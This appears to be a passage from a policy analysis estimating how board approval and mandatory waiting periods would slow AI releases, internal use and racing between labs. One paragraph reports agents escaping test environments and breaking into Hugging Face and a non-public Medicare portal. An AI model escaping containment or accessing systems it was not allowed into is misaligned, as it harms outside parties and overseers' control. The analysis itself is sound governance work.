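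Compute could also limit how quickly researchers find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in companies' computing power would affect AI ability. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

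Their argument has four steps:

1. A model's time horizon Y depends on the compute used to train it, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, S. This gives Y = F(S × C), where F is some unknown function. Better algorithms therefore have the same effect as more chips.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E. The growth rate of S is proportional to E^λ / S^β. The λ term describes how much extra experiments help, and the β term describes how much harder new ideas become to find.
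3. The growth rate of S soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stopped growing, each improvement would be harder to find than the last and progress would gradually slow.
4. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that can happen only if F is a power law, so that each doubling of S × C multiplies the time horizon by the same amount, which they estimate at about 1.37.

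If a company also divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the result is

growth of Y = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the fourth step on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. Time horizons increased with compute roughly as a power law, although the increase levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers consider this result broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

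One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In that forecast, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than the simple trend suggests. No plausible board review takes nearly that long. But a board's delay affects only its own company, so it can put that company behind its competitors in a way that a compute shortage affecting every developer doesn't.

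### If compute isn't the only limit

The second step assumes that experiments, not researchers' labour, limit how quickly algorithms improve. When Whitfill and colleagues also include this labour, the result barely changes, with halved compute growth reducing time-horizon growth by about 45%.

Automated researchers could make a bigger difference, because a company can add them much faster than it can hire people. If their work can replace some experiments, algorithms could keep improving quickly even when compute grows slowly. In the extreme case, AI would improve itself faster and faster on a fixed number of chips, but the model excludes this case by assumption.

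According to i-SCOOP, the Google DeepMind paper estimates that effective compute grows about 1.5 times a year from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and at least 3 times from algorithms, or roughly 11 times together. If algorithms could keep improving at that rate without more chips, effective compute would still triple every year.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that labour matters. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

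The estimate is uncertain, though, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

If METR is right, compute still limits progress a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which experiment compute and labour contribute equally to algorithmic progress. To double overall progress without faster growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Because labour is only half of the input to algorithms, it would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but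 didn't take part in the study, thinks researchers may now have to get about ten times as much done to double overall progress, because ideas have become harder to find.

Progress is no longer as steady as the fourth step assumes. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute, so the acceleration may partly reflect a temporary shift in how companies use their chips.

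How important a board's decision will be depends on which of these arguments is right. If compute sets the pace, companies can't shorten their development cycles much, and five days will remain a small share of each one. If AI labour can speed up the work, the cycles will shrink unless companies choose to build more ambitious models.

### What the companies say limited them in 2026

In February, Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, described infrastructure and models as "the limiting factor in terms of what the company can deliver" (quoted by Fintool). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had automated some parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google credited Argon's above-trend performance to more compute and organisational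 investment.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind was calling AI's contribution to its own development a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the faster releases. AI may have become more useful between Argon and the later models, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help with individual tasks that did little to speed up the whole process.

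A shortage of compute can also result from a management decision. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, blamed Gemini's weak position in August on Google selling huge amounts of computing power to its rivals under long-term contracts. DeepMind couldn't use those chips. Faster approval of finished models wouldn't have eased that shortage.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a failure at any stage of research can hold up the rest, and the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the important limits. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other limits shrink. People still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and OpenAI's coding agents do very little high-level planning.

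OpenAI's November update describes the agents' performance as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). Inference coding is part of preparing a model for release, so it could take up a growing share of the time before launch, as a board's decision could.

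Safety restrictions on one model don't necessarily leave chips idle. OpenAI tightened security for Astra on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company waiting for board approval could similarly use its chips for other research, although customers would still have to wait for the finished model.

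OpenAI also ran short of serving capacity in September, when it paused new Pro subscriptions. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company had increased its available compute 9.5-fold since 2023. Siddiqui noted that existing subscribers kept their access and the cheaper plans stayed open. Astra had no EU data zone for European customers who needed their data handled there (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*).

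If OpenAI had waited to release Astra until it had enough chips for everyone who wanted the model, the supply of chips might have determined the release date. The readiness date in the max(0, A − R) test therefore depends partly on how many customers a company wants to serve at launch.

### Five days in a shorter cycle

Board approval can delay a release even if it takes only a small share of the development cycle, and that share is the most time a company could save if the board decided instantly. Suppose a cycle takes 170 days, including five for the board, and AI then helps the company cut the other work from 165 days to 45. The board's five days would grow from about 3% of the cycle to 10%. Cycles of 170 and 50 days are about as long as OpenAI's median release intervals in 2023 and spring 2026, respectively.

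| | Slower cycle | Faster cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Other work | 165 days | 45 days |
| Board decision | 5 days | 5 days |
| Total | 170 days | 50 days |
| Board's share | 3% | 10% |
| Extra releases per year if the decision were instant | 3% | 11% |

The board's share of the cycle more than triples, even though its review takes no longer than before. The last row holds only if each cycle starts after the previous release. If cycles overlap, an instant board decision makes releases earlier but doesn't increase their number.

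Directors would also have to make decisions more often. At one release every 50 days, they would have a model under review for about 36 days a year, compared with 11 at the slower pace. Part-time directors might struggle to keep each review to five days, especially if the models became harder to assess.

Other fixed steps would take up even more of the cycle. The European code's 20 business days of testing would take more than half of a 50-day cycle, as would a 30-day government examination. A company that wanted to shorten such a cycle would usually gain more by starting those tests earlier than by hurrying its directors.

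A board's schedule could still delay a release substantially. If Google did take about 80 days to develop and release Argon, a five-day board decision after everything else was ready would have lengthened the cycle by 6%. Waiting 22 days for a monthly board meeting would have lengthened it by more than a quarter.

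## What days or weeks of delay cost in a race

A gate can delay a model's public release, the company's own use of the model, or the training of the next one. A late release mainly means lost sales and attention. A delay to internal use can hurt a company more in a race because each model helps to build its successor, so lost time can add up from one model to the next. Forecasts from late 2026 suggest that a 14-day delay to internal use, repeated for every model, would set AI research back much further than a single six-week delay to training.

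### Release, internal use and training

Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%. Based on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, delaying the model's release by five days would put off about $90 million in sales, or 0.5% of the quarter's revenue. A six-week delay would put off about $770 million, or nearly 5%. The real cost could be lower, because some customers would buy later, or higher, because others might switch to a rival and stay there.

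Holding back a release might lose a company customers without reducing its technical lead. Its researchers can work with the finished model while customers wait, and rivals can't yet train their own on its answers, a shortcut called distillation. The delay can still slow research a little by postponing feedback from users, which OpenAI used to improve GPT-4.

Delays to internal use, however, carry over to the next model. AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, so researchers who have to use an older model take longer to build the next one. If the gate applies to that model too, they have to wait again.

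Anthropic's 14-day waiting period delays only its capabilities researchers' use of a new model. Customers and safety researchers can use the model during those two weeks, so if Anthropic released it immediately, rivals' engineers could use it before Anthropic's capabilities researchers did. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo distinguish internal waits like this one from uniform waits, which also cover outside users.

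A hold on training delays the next model but leaves researchers and chips free for other work. Researchers can keep improving their methods, and the training run benefits from those improvements when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes mandatory waits that don't block training, partly because improvements that build up during a hold could then produce a sudden jump in ability.

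### Why 14 days can cost more than six weeks

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has a mathematical model of how quickly AI could take over AI research. Lifland (2026) used the group's modelling in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate the effect of the measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced or proposed in November. Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but measured the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

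| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
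| 60–90-day waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay happens once, and Anthropic's research continues during it. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. That estimate is still compatible with Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial, because customers could get the next model six weeks late even if the company's research fell only a few days behind.

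A waiting period applies to every model, so the delays add up. Suppose a company needs 60 days to develop each generation with its newest model, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If researchers have to use the older model for the first 14 days, they do only about 9 days' worth of work at the newer model's pace. The next generation therefore arrives almost 5 days late, and the sixth arrives 28 days late.

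Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer badly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude once AI starts improving itself. Six waits would add up to at most 84 days of delay, and only if all research stopped during each one. In practice, research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind the new one.

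The estimated delays from a 14-day wait range from two weeks to 37 days, mainly because the milestones come at different times. Superintelligence comes last, so more waits have accumulated by then. Research would also be moving faster by then, so a 14-day-old model would be further behind the newest one. The estimates are consistent, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

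They also depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the 60–90-day waiting rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that had to wait only after major new models would lose less time. Lifland's figures are highly uncertain medians, and nobody can yet check them against what happened.

Both posts argue that Amodei's proposals don't buy enough time, so their writers had little reason to exaggerate the delays. Someone who thinks delays are damaging could suspect them of understating the delays instead. The forecasts are also about when these capabilities will arrive, not how far one company would fall behind another. A company would lose ground if it waited alone, but not necessarily if every company had to wait.

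Limiting compute would have a much larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. elifland and romeo would combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately while the benefits of waiting are longer-term.

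### Converting days into ability

A rough conversion is possible using time horizons, which measure ability by the length of task a model can handle. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If one company stopped all development for *d* days while a rival continued at this rate, the rival's time horizon would grow by a factor of

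2^(d/110)

The best public models in METR's update could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. The table shows where a delayed company would be when its rival reached that level, if the two had started out equal.

| Development stops for | Rival's advantage in task length | Delayed company's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3% | 26.2 hours |
| 14 days | 9% | 24.7 hours |
| 22 days | 15% | 23.5 hours |
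| 6 weeks | 30% | 20.7 hours |
| 4 months | 116% | 12.5 hours |

The 22-day row matches the wait for a monthly board meeting in the Google example. All of these figures assume that development stops, which a gate on public release doesn't require, so they are too high for most board decisions. They could become too low if progress speeds up further. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a five-day stop would have set a developer back only about half as much.

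A difference of 3% would be very hard to detect. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of model ability, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. OpenAI released them 259 days apart, an average gain of about 0.16 points every five days. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 alone is 155.4 to 165.8.

### How far apart the competitors are

The same index shows how close the leading companies were in early 2026.

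| Company | Model | Release in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | 155.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 156.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.2 |

The first six models' scores are within 1.5 points of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in any one score. Muse Spark scored slightly below models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released 62 days earlier, so by this measure Meta was about two months behind. A five-day delay would be about 8% of that gap, and a six-week delay about two-thirds.

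Since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. A five-day delay equals about 4% of that lag, and a six-week delay about a third. The real lag may be longer, since 8 points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain.

Many developers of open models, especially in China, also have far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

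A company with more compute can recover lost time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States leads China by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. At that speed, an American lab that stopped for six weeks could make up the lost ground in about seven weeks.

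This is less reassuring if the rival can steal the American lab's models or copy its methods, as Parrack acknowledges. It also doesn't help one American company against another with a similar number of chips. A slow board is therefore more likely to make OpenAI lose ground to Anthropic or Google than to a Chinese developer.

A company that falls behind could lose influence as well as customers. Amodei believes that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' safety practices when it is ahead, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

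### Where a slow decision could hurt

OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. If a board had held back either model for five days, the other company would have had the attention to itself. The advantage might not have lasted, since Google released a slightly higher-scoring model two weeks later. It's unclear how many customers choose a model because it came out a few days before another.

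Delay is more dangerous when a model is already causing harm. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, according to Parrack. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity. There is no known case of a slow board keeping a faulty model in use, but if staff had to wait several days for directors before shutting down such agents, the agents could do much more damage.

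A gate could also delay the replacement for a harmful model. In an example from annawang, a model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. A rule that treats the patched model like any other new model would prolong the emergency.

Avoiding a failure can save more time than a review takes. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might therefore be little or no slower overall. By the same reasoning, a five-day board review would save more time than it took if it prevented one six-week setback in every eight releases. However, directors who only see finished models can't prevent a training run from failing.

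A slow decision could be especially damaging when a company is trying to secure compute. If its directors took too long and it lost a long-term deal like the ones Google made with its own rivals, the company might have to wait for a new data centre. No such case is publicly known.

How much a gate on internal use slows research depends on how much AI is speeding that research up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. If the acceleration continues, losing access to the newest model would slow researchers more and more.

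Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit for Anthropic's faster progress. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for their experiments. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. The argument uses a model in which

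software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In this model, a new AI system that makes researchers 1.5 times as productive speeds up progress only 1.25 times if the number of chips stays the same, so waiting sets a developer back less. In the earlier example with six generations, a 14-day wait would set the developer back about 17 days instead of 28, and a five-day board decision on internal use about 6 days instead of 10.

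A delay of 6 or 10 days would matter little between companies that are two months apart. It could change their order if they were only a week apart, as OpenAI and Anthropic may sometimes be, but the board would have to approve internal use as well. The known powers of OpenAI's directors mainly concern releases.

### Ways to shorten a decision

Directors can delegate urgent decisions. The power to stop something is the easiest to delegate, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous model running. OpenAI's staff can already pause work over a suspected security breach. annawang would also let an auditor authorise early use of one named version of a model to deal with a specific incident. A standards body or legislature would later confirm or revoke the decision.

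Delegating ordinary approvals is riskier. If the delegate is an executive who wants to release the model, the board no longer provides much of a check. An independent director who can be reached at any time would be better, although one person is more likely than a committee to miss something.

A board can also make some decisions in advance. It might approve a budget for computing contracts so that managers can sign a deal the same day. Or it might set launch criteria, as OpenAI planned, though these work best for problems the directors can foresee. A test written for an earlier model might not reveal a new form of dishonesty, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

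Review can also run in parallel with development. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would regularly take copies of a model during training and send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version. Staff would have to wait a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, before using a copy for anything other than safety testing. Training would continue during the wait, so researchers could keep working, though always with a slightly old version.

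A looser version of this rule would start the waiting period when the developer submitted an earlier copy that was similar enough to the final model. The wait could then be over by the time training ended. But testers would have examined a slightly different model, as they did with o1, and someone would have to judge whether the difference mattered.

Directors could also review test results as they arrive. If they had already spent their five days on the earlier results, they might need only a few hours for the last ones. A serious problem in the final tests would take longer to discuss, but engineers would usually need that time to fix it anyway.
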